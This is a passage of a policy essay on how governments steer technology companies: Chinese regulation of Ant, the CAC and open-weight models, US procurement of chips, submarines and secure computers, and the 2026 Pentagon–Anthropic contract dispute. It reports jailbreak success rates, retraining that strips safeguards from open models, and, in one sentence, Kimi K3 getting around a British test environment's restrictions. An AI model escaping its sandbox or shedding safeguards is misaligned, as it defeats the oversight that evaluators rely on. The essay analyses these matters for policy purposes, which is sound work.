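China's most famous intervention in a technology company was the suspension of Ant Group's stock market listing in 2020, which had nothing to do with AI. Ant was a payments and lending company controlled by Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba. It was about to sell at least $34 billion of shares, which would have been the largest listing in history at that time. On October 24, Ma told a conference in Shanghai that Chinese banks had a pawnshop mentality and that regulators stifled innovation. Regulators summoned him on November 2. The next day, the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the listing, two days before trading would have begun.

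In April 2021 China's antitrust regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), or 4 percent of its 2019 sales in China, for stopping merchants from selling on rival sites. Alibaba accepted the fine and ended the practice. That September it promised 100 billion yuan to projects for "common prosperity", Xi Jinping's campaign against inequality. No law required this pledge, which was more than five times the fine. In 1965, by contrast, Sumitomo Metals responded to pressure from Japan's industry ministry by threatening to sue.

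Regulators had serious reasons to worry about Ant, which arranged a huge number of consumer loans but kept only about 2 percent of them on its own books. Still, founders in China learned from the timing that criticizing officials could be ruinous. The case also went beyond steering, because Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023.

The political pressure was also expensive. By October 2022 Alibaba's American shares had lost about four-fifths of their value, although pandemic lockdowns and an American threat to delist Chinese companies also contributed. In February 2025 Xi invited Ma and other founders, including DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng, to a televised meeting meant to encourage private business.

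For an AI lab, L has no obvious upper limit. A Chinese founder who ignores a request from the CAC can't assume that the worst outcome is a delayed filing, or count on a court to stop something worse. Officials can therefore get results with a hint. A hint works equally well for asking a lab to test a model for dangerous abilities and for asking it to delete an embarrassing answer.

Golden shares give the state a less visible way to influence companies. In April 2021 an investment company owned by state bodies, including a fund backed by the CAC, bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Beijing unit and received one of the unit's three board seats. ByteDance now makes Doubao, one of China's most popular AI models. State investors bought similar stakes in units of the social network Weibo in 2020 and of Alibaba in 2023.

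A state director can learn about a product before launch, which raises p. Because the state owns only 1 percent, it also has almost no financial reason to spare the company. But these stakes are in units that run news, video and social media services, and nobody has reported a state director asking for tests of a model's dangerous abilities. Golden shares probably add little to what the CAC can already see and do through the filing.

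### Engineers, foreign sales and chips

In 2026 officials became much more worried about AI leaving the country. They began requiring some leading AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get permission before traveling abroad. By late September they had extended this requirement to the spouses and children of some executives, even for short trips, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). It is not a complete ban, according to Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), and it is unclear whether every specialist's family faces the same rule. A regulation in force since September 15 lets officials stop people who endanger the country's "industrial or technological security" from leaving, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*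 (2026).

Moving a company abroad offers little protection. Meta bought Manus, an AI startup with Chinese founders, for $2 billion, and in April 2026 China's state planning agency ordered Meta to undo the purchase. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that officials were also investigating other startups that had moved abroad. Over the previous month the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and the startup Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) to discuss limiting foreigners' access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

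The state also presses companies over which chips they use. In September 2025 the CAC told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market, the Financial Times reported. A month earlier it had reported that officials encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. The training kept failing, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips, and the model missed its planned release in May. Industrial policy thus delayed a leading lab's release by several months, though the state did not intend the delay.

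The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so it is easy to read too much into official statements about it. These measures all protect Chinese technology from foreigners. They do not require anyone to make a model less dangerous, and the travel rules could make safety work harder by keeping Chinese researchers away from foreign colleagues. Bloomberg's reporting also suggests that ambitious engineers may emigrate early, before officials consider them important enough to restrict.

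### The national team

China has also tried to steer AI companies by granting them privileges. In November 2017 the science ministry named four national champions and assigned each a specialty: self-driving cars to Baidu, city management to Alibaba, medical imaging to Tencent and speech to iFlytek. The ministry added SenseTime, for computer vision, in 2018 and ten more companies in 2019. Reporters called the group the "national team".

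Members had to build platforms that smaller companies could use. In return, they received prestige and an advantage in winning official contracts. Gregory Allen, an American defense analyst, wrote in *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019) that members also got a privileged role in setting technical standards and some assurance that state-owned companies would not compete with them.

The title gave officials little leverage. Unlike South Korea's science ministry in its contest for a national AI model, they did not drop the weakest members in regular rounds, so members had less reason to fear losing their place. Companies could also succeed without the title. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai never belonged to the team, yet by 2026 all three had models that competed with the best American ones on price. A safety condition attached to membership would not have applied to them.

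### What the labs did differently

The CAC's effect on political answers is easy to see. When the American company Promptfoo put 1,360 prompts about sensitive Chinese subjects to DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, the model refused about 85 percent of them. Chinese rules are almost certainly the cause, since foreign models of similar ability answer most such questions and DeepSeek had no commercial reason to refuse them. The effect on training data is harder to judge because companies have to reject any source with more than 5 percent forbidden content but rarely publish what they left out.

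There is much less sign of an effect on severe risks. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, signed safety commitments organized by a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams and to attack their own models to find weaknesses. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, reported in *State of AI Safety in China* (2025) that the number of Chinese research papers on the safety of advanced AI had more than doubled in a year. Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory also published a framework that proposed limits on dangerous abilities that no developer should cross.

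Published test results from the companies have been much rarer. One exception came in September 2025, when DeepSeek described its safety tests of R1 in *Nature* after the journal's reviewers asked for more detail. The reviewers had no power over DeepSeek's business, but they got it to disclose more about safety than two years of government filings had. In November Concordia began publishing its own tests of Chinese and foreign models for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks.

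The US government's testing center, CAISI, published a harsh assessment of DeepSeek that same autumn. When its testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI belongs to a government that wants American models to win, and it tested copies it ran itself, without the additional filters on DeepSeek's own service that might have blocked some of those answers. Still, these objections can hardly explain all of such a large gap. A model can be trained to avoid Chinese politics very reliably and still be easy to jailbreak into helping criminals.

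Officials' enforcement has also focused on other issues. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified during the year, driven by requirements to label AI-generated content and by new rules for particular industries. In September the CAC was checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' questions to Anthropic's model Claude, according to InternetUA, which cited Gizmodo. This shows that the CAC is willing to investigate the country's best labs, though this case concerned data handling.

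Some of this may be changing. Thorbecke (2026) argues in *The AI arms race has a new front* that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern. If so, the labs' published tests should soon reflect the change.

### Models that nobody can recall

Many Chinese labs publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns during training. Anyone with enough computing power can then download the model, change it and run it privately. The developer can't withdraw those copies or repair a flaw in all of them. Framework 3.0 lists this problem among the risks of open models and adds that users can weaken or remove the safeguards.

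Retraining has already defeated the CAC's most carefully enforced rules. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions about subjects censored in China. If a small team could undo safeguards that the Chinese government cared about intensely, a determined attacker could very likely undo weaker ones against cyberattacks or weapons. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall sees China's open models as exposing the limits of any safeguard that depends on the developer.

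The filing rules apply to services for the public in mainland China, so publishing weights does not clearly require approval. But Beijing could stop it, through the law or otherwise. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that officials did not consider recent releases such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Open models also bring China considerable benefits. They spread Chinese technology around the world, undercut expensive American rivals, and help startups that can't get enough chips to serve every customer themselves.

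Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change this policy, because the strongest models need hardware worth millions of dollars and the government closely monitors Chinese social media. Webster thinks a cyber threat to China's own interests is a more likely trigger. For now, Chinese models are weaker at cyberattacks than American ones. In July 2026, CAISI and the UK government's AI Security Institute published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which included a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent.

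A low score gives officials some time to act, but only until a dangerous model appears. If a lab publishes a model that scores 76 percent, a ban the following week will achieve very little. Webster's inference also assumes that officials made an informed decision about each release. They may not have tested the models for such abilities, since the national standard doesn't require it. In August, a month after the cyber test, Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at the British institute.

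At a meeting in May 2026, Chinese legal experts proposed a more systematic approach, with three tiers for open-source AI. A journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary. Basic tools would need only a simple filing, and more advanced ones would need a security review. Developers could release the most sensitive models only inside China, or not at all. Policy analysts interviewed for Shen (2026), *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, thought the rules might change soon. The commerce ministry's talks with labs that summer also covered open models, but they were about keeping foreigners out, and developers would still be unable to recall a model that only Chinese users could download.

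### Could the CAC test for severe risks?

On a favorable reading, China has built most of what a government would need to steer private labs toward safety. Officials get access to a chatbot before launch and can send it back as often as they like, and companies obey. To check for dangerous abilities, officials would mainly need different tests and people who know how to run them. There is also political backing. Xi said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", and a foreign ministry official said in August that China was speeding up its research into a broader AI law.

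The unfavorable reading starts with the CAC's expertise, which is in content. By 2024 its staff were already struggling with the number of filings. That August the agency's head promised to reduce companies' compliance costs, which would be hard to do while requiring weeks of expert testing for each model. Training models to refuse political questions also takes up engineers who could do other safety work. Framework 3.0 itself calls innovation the first priority, and open models are one of China's great commercial successes.

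Secrecy is a more basic problem. The CAC does not publish its refusals or its reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether it held back a model because it was dangerous or because it criticized the Party. A lab that thinks a decision is wrong has little chance of overturning it in court. The government can also hide an AI accident that other countries urgently need to know about, just as it can hide embarrassing news.

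These objections are strong reasons not to copy the whole system, but a country could copy parts of it. Baidu waited for approval because it wanted Chinese customers, and the rule would have worked on it without golden shares, exit bans or the example of Jack Ma. Democracies already require similar approval for new medicines, which companies can't sell until a regulator has seen the evidence. Those regulators publish their reasons, and companies can challenge their decisions in court. A country that adopted launch approval for AI would need to apply it to published weights as well as to chatbots. It would also need some way to see the models that labs use only internally, because a model can escape its developer's control before it is on sale.

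## How US defense purchasing made products safer, and where it failed

China's internet regulator can block a chatbot from every customer in the country. A purchasing agency can only refuse to buy a product itself, but if it dominates the market as a buyer (a monopsony), its refusal can be almost as powerful. The US government bought nearly all of the first integrated circuits, and the US Navy is the only customer for American nuclear submarines. Both used their buying power to make private companies build more reliable products. In the 1980s the Pentagon tried to make commercial computers more secure in the same way, but most of the industry's customers were civilians, and it largely failed.

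### How a buyer enforces a requirement

The buyer first writes a specification of what a product must do and what conditions it must survive. Companies that want the work submit samples for qualification tests, and the buyer lists those that pass. Once production starts, the buyer can put inspectors in the factory. When the computer maker Univac was developing an aerospace computer, it had quality staff at its chip supplier, Westinghouse, every week, according to an engineer's memoir on the VIP Club's website. When the goods arrive, the buyer tests them again and refuses to pay for any that fail.

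A supplier has reason to comply when C < p × L, where C is the cost of complying, p is the chance of being caught if it doesn't, and L is what it would then lose. When the buyer is the military, inspections and tests raise p, and L is the unpaid bill plus any future orders. A buyer can also lower C by paying for the extra work, which a regulator seldom does. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic 1988) reports that in the middle and late 1950s the military paid roughly twice as much per semiconductor device as private customers did.

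### Chips for missiles and the Moon

The military wanted better electronics because its equipment kept breaking. A 1952 study found that faulty vacuum tubes kept 60 percent of the Navy's electronic equipment from working satisfactorily. Equipment was also becoming more complex. The B-58 bomber had twelve times as many active electronic components as the B-17 of the Second World War, according to Air Force Systems Command's *Integrated Circuits Come of Age*, a report from about 1965. A system with enough parts will often fail even if each part is reliable. If a missile has 10,000 parts, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in flight, the chance that they all work is 37 percent.

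An integrated circuit puts several components and their connections on one piece of semiconductor, which removes many of the joints where failures occurred. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated the first one in 1958, without government funding. Private customers were skeptical, and IBM, the largest of them, decided not to use integrated circuits in its new System/360 computers. But in 1962 NASA chose them for the Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer, and the Air Force soon did the same for its Minuteman II nuclear missile.

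The economist John Tilton published the following figures in 1971. The government purchases for 1962 to 1964 are estimates.

| Year | Total US shipments | Government purchases | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $4 million | 100% |
| 1963 | $16 million | $15 million | 94% |
| 1964 | $41 million | $35 million | 85% |
| 1965 | $79 million | $57 million | 72% |
| 1966 | $148 million | $78 million | 53% |
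| 1967 | $228 million | $98 million | 43% |
| 1968 | $312 million | $115 million | 37% |

Over the same years, Tilton's average price for an integrated circuit fell from $50 to $2.33, largely because manufacturers gained experience. Each time the industry doubled the total number of devices it had ever made, production costs fell by 20 to 30 percent, according to Tilton's estimate in Mowery (2011), *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*. At 25 percent per doubling, 10 or 11 doublings would explain the whole drop. The government bought the expensive early chips, and civilian customers bought them after the price had fallen.

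Each Apollo computer used about 4,000 integrated circuits, according to the Computer History Museum (2017). The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) designed the computer, and Raytheon built it. MIT's Eldon Hall explained in *A Case History of the AGC Integrated Logic Circuits* (1965) that the designers used one very simple circuit for all the computer's logic. They could then order the same part in huge numbers from several competing makers and learn quickly how often it failed.

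*The Application of Failure Analysis in Procuring and Screening of Integrated Circuits* (Hanley, Partridge and Hall, 1965) describes Raytheon's severe tests of each lot of up to 5,000 chips. Raytheon's staff moved the chips back and forth between 150°C and −65°C, checked them for leaks and spun them at 20,000 times the force of gravity. They baked the chips for a week and operated them for another week. They also shook and struck a sample of each lot, then opened those chips to look for defects.

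Testing every chip was not enough, because some defects, such as slow corrosion, could go undetected in two weeks of tests and cause a failure months later. So engineers examined the failed chips to find out why they had failed. If the cause was likely to affect the whole lot, they could reject all of it, including the chips that had passed. They also sent their findings to the manufacturer and took a company off the approved list if its quality kept getting worse.

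Quality varied widely between manufacturers. In one comparison of three companies, the best one's chips had no failures under the computer's operating conditions, while the worst one's had 26. Quality could also change suddenly at a single company. MIT bought none of the circuits between June and October 1964, so one maker shut down its production line. After the line restarted, several lots had a mixture of defects, including kinds that tests could not reliably catch. The buyers waived the limits for these lots because they were unsure where the limits should be, and some of the chips later failed.

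By June 1966, the chips in working Apollo computers were failing about once every 33 million hours of use, according to figures from Hall (1966).

### Did civilian chips improve too?

The military influenced civilian products mainly through the factories. A 1967 Apollo study, listed by the NASA Office of Logic Design, linked failures directly to changes in the manufacturers' plants. A company that fixed a fault on a shared production line would therefore have improved its civilian chips too. The Pentagon also required that a second company be able to make an identical version of each part, so suppliers had to share designs and production methods with competitors.

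The tests themselves spread more slowly. A 1967 report for NASA, *High Reliability Screening of Semiconductor and Integrated Circuit Devices* (Lombardi, McDonough and Padden), applied similar screening to chips from Texas Instruments, Fairchild and Signetics. The Pentagon issued a common set of test methods, MIL-STD-883, in 1968, and chipmakers came to use many of them to check the reliability of commercial designs. But few civilian customers would pay to have every chip baked and spun. A simple Fairchild circuit cost 99 cents in November 1965 (*The Integrated-Circuit Industry*, Electronics World), which left little money for weeks of individual testing.

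Chipmakers would probably have improved reliability eventually without the government, because a civilian computer with thousands of unreliable chips is useless too. IBM's refusal suggests that military orders brought the improvement forward, perhaps by several years. These orders are weaker evidence that a buyer can make companies adopt a safeguard that has no value to their other customers, such as one that stops a chatbot from helping someone build a weapon.

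### What the Navy changed after the *Thresher*

On April 10, 1963, the nuclear submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. In *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), Sullivan told Congress the Navy's best guess was that a pipe joint burst and seawater sprayed onto electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor. The crew tried to surface by blowing air into the ballast tanks, but ice probably blocked the air pipes.

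The Navy had been warned about the *Thresher*'s silver-brazed joints, about 3,000 of which were exposed to full sea pressure. At the submarine's last overhaul, the shipyard checked 145 of these with a new ultrasonic method, as many as it could without delaying the ship, and found that 14 percent were substandard. If the rest were similar, the submarine went to sea with more than 400 substandard joints.

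The Navy created its submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, less than two months after the sinking. Submarines, including those from private shipyards, need its certification before their sea trials and again before unrestricted service. The program covers only the parts that keep water out or help a flooded submarine return to the surface. Other programs deal with fires, weapons and the reactor.

Certification depends on what the Navy calls objective quality evidence. For a weld, this includes a record of the work, test results and the signature of the worker who certifies that the weld meets the requirements. The Navy must also be able to show that the correct material went into the correct place. Sullivan told Congress that the Navy can't certify work without such evidence, however good the work is. The Navy keeps the records for the life of the submarine, and anyone who later opens a certified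 system has to document the repair the same way.

Three separate offices share control. A program manager handles the submarine's cost and schedule. Technical authorities set the engineering standards, and only they can approve an exception. A safety office audits the work. Any of the three can stop a certification until the problem is fixed, so a manager who is behind schedule can't simply accept a doubtful weld. On the *Thresher*, the schedule had determined how many joints the shipyard checked.

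There are two main kinds of audit. One checks a sample of a particular submarine's equipment against the records. The other examines an organization's working methods and includes watching its staff work. The auditors visit private shipyards as well as the Navy's own yards and headquarters.

The Navy can't easily punish a shipbuilder by buying from another, because only two American companies build nuclear submarines. But it can refuse to accept a submarine, and it pays for the extra work through the contract. Senior managers from the builders also often go on the sea trials, which gives them a personal reason to make sure the welds are sound.

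### How much the loss record proves

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or one every three years. From 1963 until Sullivan's testimony in 2003, it lost one, the USS *Scorpion*, in 1968. The *Scorpion* did not have SUBSAFE certification, and the Navy has never lost a submarine that did.

At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 13 submarines in those 40 years, so luck can't explain the improvement. But SUBSAFE may not explain all of it, because the old rate includes the dangerous submarines of the 1910s and 1920s. Between the end of the Second World War and 1963, the Navy lost only three. The *Cochino* had a battery fire, the *Stickleback* collided with a destroyer escort, and only the *Thresher* clearly had the kind of accident SUBSAFE was meant to prevent.

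At a rate of one such loss in 18 years, we would expect about 2.2 in the next 40. If accidents happen at random, the chance of having none is e^−2.2, or about 11 percent, so a perfect record on this narrower measure is encouraging but far from conclusive. The *Scorpion* doesn't help much as a comparison, because Sullivan said the evidence pointed to a cause that SUBSAFE would not have prevented.

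The Navy's experience in the 1980s is another reason for caution. Reviews found that people had become complacent and begun to treat the standards as goals instead of firm requirements. No submarine sank as a result, so the problem was visible only in audits. Records can also be misleading. In 2021 a metallurgist at a foundry in Washington State pleaded guilty to fraud after faking test results for submarine steel for about three decades.

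SUBSAFE almost certainly made submarines safer, though nobody can say how many it saved. The strongest evidence is its requirement for proof that joints are sound. The *Thresher* sailed with hundreds of doubtful joints because nobody had to provide that proof.

### The Orange Book

In 1970 the Air Force wanted a computer that people without security clearances could share with colleagues who handled secret missions. A panel of experts had just concluded that no existing system could do this safely. The Air Force paid for research on a system designed to be secure, but the funding collapsed in 1976.

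The Pentagon then tried to use the commercial market by grading the security of ordinary products, expecting companies to compete for higher grades. It opened an evaluation center within the National Security Agency in 1981 and published its criteria in 1983, in a document called the Orange Book after the color of its cover. Steven Lipner, who reviewed drafts of the document and later led a project at Digital Equipment to meet its top grade, tells the story in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015).

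The grades, from lowest to highest, were D, C1, C2, B1, B2, B3 and A1. A C2 system had to identify each user, let users control who could open their files, and keep a log of what people did. Systems graded B1 or higher also had to label classified information and stop users from passing it to anyone without clearance. An A1 system needed mathematical verification of its design.

Officials expected companies to start at C2 and work their way up. But companies soon found they could not predict their grades. A draft of the criteria had named IBM's security product RACF as an example of C2, yet RACF received only a C1 in 1984. It apparently did not ensure that new files were free of data left over from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought fixing this would slow the computer too much, although a competing product had done it and earned a C2.

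That requirement was at least fairly clear. Others depended on how the evaluators interpreted phrases such as "named objects", the parts of a system that needed access controls. One contributor to the evaluators' online forum defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Evaluators also demanded detailed design documents even for C2, so companies had to hire people to write documents that their own programmers had no use for.

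All of this made evaluations slow and expensive. By 1990 the center had completed 12 at C2 and four at B1, counting repeat evaluations of the same products. Only two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or higher.

### "C2 by '92"

In 1987 the government told agencies that handled national security information to use systems rated at least C2, and officials adopted the slogan "C2 by '92". The number of evaluations the center completed did grow, but late, from six in 1992 to 17 in 1994, its busiest year. Microsoft's Windows NT 3.5 received its C2 rating in July 1995, after its successor had gone on sale, and the rating covered only computers with no network connection.

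The requirement was also easy to avoid. A 1988 Defense Department directive let the official who approved a system accept other safeguards if the required features would cost too much, take too long or disrupt operations. Companies knew that an agency that needed new computers in a hurry could hope for a waiver.

The deadline did not help the higher grades, where the Pentagon had expected the most important work. Digital had spent much of the 1980s on an A1 system that would let a VAX computer handle secret and unclassified work separately. Digital canceled it in 1990, while customers were testing it, because too few people wanted to buy it. IBM had built a B2 system for personal computers but gave it to a small security company instead of continuing to sell it.

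Government agencies bought few of these systems, and civilians had little use for them. A bank may want to control who sees an account, but it doesn't sort its staff and files into secret and top secret. Even the military found the strict controls awkward, and when the Naval Research Laboratory tried them in an email system, the result was almost unusable. By 1990 civilian demand was growing quickly for cheaper computers that could work together, and a company that spent years on an A1 evaluation risked missing that market.

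Lipner calls the effort a failure if its purpose was to create a good supply of high-security systems. The C2 grade has a better claim to success, because most major companies obtained it and its main features are now common. But companies might well have added passwords and access controls anyway, since civilian customers wanted them too. When independent researchers began attacking commercial products in the late 1990s, products that had passed evaluation did no better than those that hadn't. The evaluators had spent years checking features and documents, which poorly measured whether someone could break in.

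### When buying power is enough

A buyer's share of sales largely determines L. Suppose a company sells $100 million of chips a year at a 20 percent profit, and a new safety requirement would cost it $10 million a year. If it refuses, it loses its government sales but keeps the rest. At the government's 1964 share of 85 percent, refusing would cost the company $17 million a year in profit, so it complies. At the 1968 share of 37 percent, refusing would cost only $7.4 million, so it refuses. Complying and refusing cost the same when the government's share is 50 percent.

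The government could make up the difference by paying more. At a 37 percent share, it would need to pay $2.6 million more, a 7 percent increase. At a 10 percent share, it would need to pay $8 million more on purchases of $10 million, an 80 percent increase. A small buyer can still impose a requirement that is cheap to meet, but it quickly becomes unable to afford the increase as the requirement gets more expensive.

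These figures assume that the buyer always notices a refusal and acts on it. To notice a refusal, the buyer needs a requirement it can test. A leak test on a chip gives the same result whoever runs it, but a company could not know in advance what the Orange Book's evaluators would consider relevant. The buyer also needs access to the production process, because some of the worst defects don't appear in the finished product. The Apollo engineers could trace corrosion to the way a factory washed and dried its chips only because they knew how the factory worked. For an AI model, that would mean access to the training data, training methods and developers' internal tests.

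Acting on a failure means refusing to waive the requirement when the product is late. Every specification contains mistakes, so a buyer can't ban waivers altogether, and both Apollo and SUBSAFE allowed them. But the person who grants a waiver should not be someone who is blamed for delays. SUBSAFE follows that rule. In the Pentagon's computer purchases, an official who also had to keep the system running could grant the waiver.

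A company can also make a special version for the government and leave its civilian product unchanged. That protects only soldiers and astronauts, and the special version tends to fall behind the civilian one. According to Mowery, by the 1970s military chips could survive more heat and vibration than civilian chips but often performed worse.

### The turn to commercial products

The government's share of integrated circuit purchases fell to 10 percent by 1978. Two years later the Pentagon started VHSIC, a program to develop faster chips for weapons. It was supposed to take six years and cost a little over $200 million, but took ten years, cost nearly $900 million and missed its objectives. Intel refused to join. By 1988, Slomovic reports, only one aircraft was receiving circuit cards with the new chips, while Intel was about to unveil a civilian processor with more than a million transistors.

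In June 1994 Defense Secretary William Perry told purchasing officials to describe the performance they needed and to buy commercial products where possible. They now needed a waiver to use a detailed military specification. Congress passed a law that year giving commercial products preference across the government. The Pentagon had good reasons to change. Its specifications often made it pay more for older technology, and many civilian chips had become reliable enough for military use.

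But the Pentagon also gave up much of its say over how companies designed and made their products. Under the new purchasing rules, agencies were to rely on a commercial supplier's own quality controls instead of inspecting the goods before delivery, unless inspection during production was normal in that market. For commercial software, agencies were generally to accept the license the company offered the public. An agency that buys an AI lab's standard model on those terms has no more right than any other customer to see how the lab trained it.

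## The Pentagon's contracts with AI labs and the dispute with Anthropic

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to develop military uses of AI. Within eight months it was threatening to blacklist Anthropic unless the company dropped two limits on how the military could use its model, Claude. The Pentagon used its power over Anthropic to demand fewer restrictions, unlike the Navy and the Apollo engineers, who had used their buying power to demand safer products.

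### A small customer

Anthropic's agreement ran for two years, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) in one of the two lawsuits that followed. The agreement could therefore bring in at most about $100 million a year, or 0.7 percent of Anthropic's sales, which were running at about $14 billion a year in February 2026.

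The share was even smaller for the two largest companies. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) put OpenAI's revenue at about $50 billion a year in late November, and $100 million is 0.2 percent of that. Google's parent, Alphabet, took in more than $400 billion in 2025. xAI was the exception. Its revenue was only about $107 million in the third quarter of 2025, so the Pentagon could have become one of its largest customers. xAI has since merged with Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, which has much bigger government contracts to protect.

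If a lab keeps 20 percent of its sales as profit, losing $100 million in annual sales costs it $20 million a year. A lab that cared only about that money would refuse any request that cost more than that to meet. Civilian agencies could threaten to withhold even less. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for much of the government, arranged for agencies to get Claude for $1.

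The labs had other reasons to want military work. Anthropic had gone through 18 months of vetting to get a Top Secret clearance for its facilities, and defense contractors had built Claude into their own products. Business from those contractors and other companies that sold to the military was worth far more to Anthropic than the Pentagon's own contract, and the Pentagon later aimed its threats at these companies.

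### Two limits on Claude

Anthropic already gave the military more freedom than it gave its other customers. By January 2026 its policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It still banned mass surveillance of Americans and what the company called lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose a target and attack it without a human decision.

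These two bans existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts and had no technical way to enforce the bans once Claude was running on military systems. It would probably learn of a violation only from a leak or a news report, so it had almost no way to raise p in the compliance condition, C < p × L.

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its new AI platform for military staff. It told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two bans.

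Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be very serious. He also argued that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. For example, the US government can buy records of people's movements from commercial data brokers without a warrant. Reading millions of these records once took more analysts than any agency had, but a model could do it cheaply, and much of that use might be lawful.

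On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. (The administration calls the Pentagon the Department of War and Hegseth the Secretary of War.) Anthropic was the one supplier that would not accept the language.

American forces' capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3 made the argument worse. According to press reports that Anthropic gave the court, the company later raised concerns with Palantir, a defense contractor, about its technology's role in the operation. Officials took this to mean that Anthropic might interfere with operations it disliked. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use of Claude in the Maduro operation, and the government has not identified anything Anthropic did to stop it.

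### The deadline

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers government systems. The Pentagon would also stop it from working with other agencies or with anyone affiliated with the Pentagon.

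Hegseth also warned that the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president make companies fill military orders before civilian ones.

The two threats contradicted each other, as Lin later pointed out, because one implied that Anthropic was indispensable and the other that it was dangerous. The Defense Production Act threat was also legally doubtful. Giving the military priority for a product is a familiar use of the law, but forcing a company to retrain a model or sell on terms it has never offered would be much less so. The government never tried to do either, so no court has ruled on the question.

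Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump posted that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and announced that no company doing business with the US military could do any business with Anthropic.

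Read literally, this would have covered Amazon and Google, which sell cloud computing to the Pentagon and supply much of the computing power that Anthropic needs to train and run Claude. A customer that accounted for less than 1 percent of Anthropic's sales was now threatening its ability to operate. In the earlier terms, C was unchanged, but L had grown from $20 million a year to potentially the whole company.

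On March 2, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei, wrote the memo that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, and Anthropic received the letter on March 4. That same morning, Michael emailed that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Later that week, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all military systems within 180 days.

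### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, which both use the phrase "supply chain risk" but define it differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 decision by Congress to protect military systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
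| Which court reviews it | An ordinary federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Result for Anthropic | Lin struck it down on August 27, 2026 | The D.C. Circuit upheld it, 2–1, on September 25, 2026 |

Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. On March 26, Lin blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's boycott and the designation made under the 2010 law, and in August ruled all three unlawful. The boycott was the easiest to decide because the government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed it.

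On the designation, Judge Lin read the 2010 law as covering secret sabotage, and concluded that a supplier does not become an adversary by arguing openly about its contract. The government first claimed that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation. Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, said in a written declaration that the company can't reach, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it, and the government offered no evidence against this. It then argued instead that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides whether to install it, and that many other software suppliers could try the same thing.

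The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Its rules required the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it while negotiating with the company. The law required Hegseth to explain to Congress what milder measures the Pentagon had considered, but the letters to Congress did not include this explanation.

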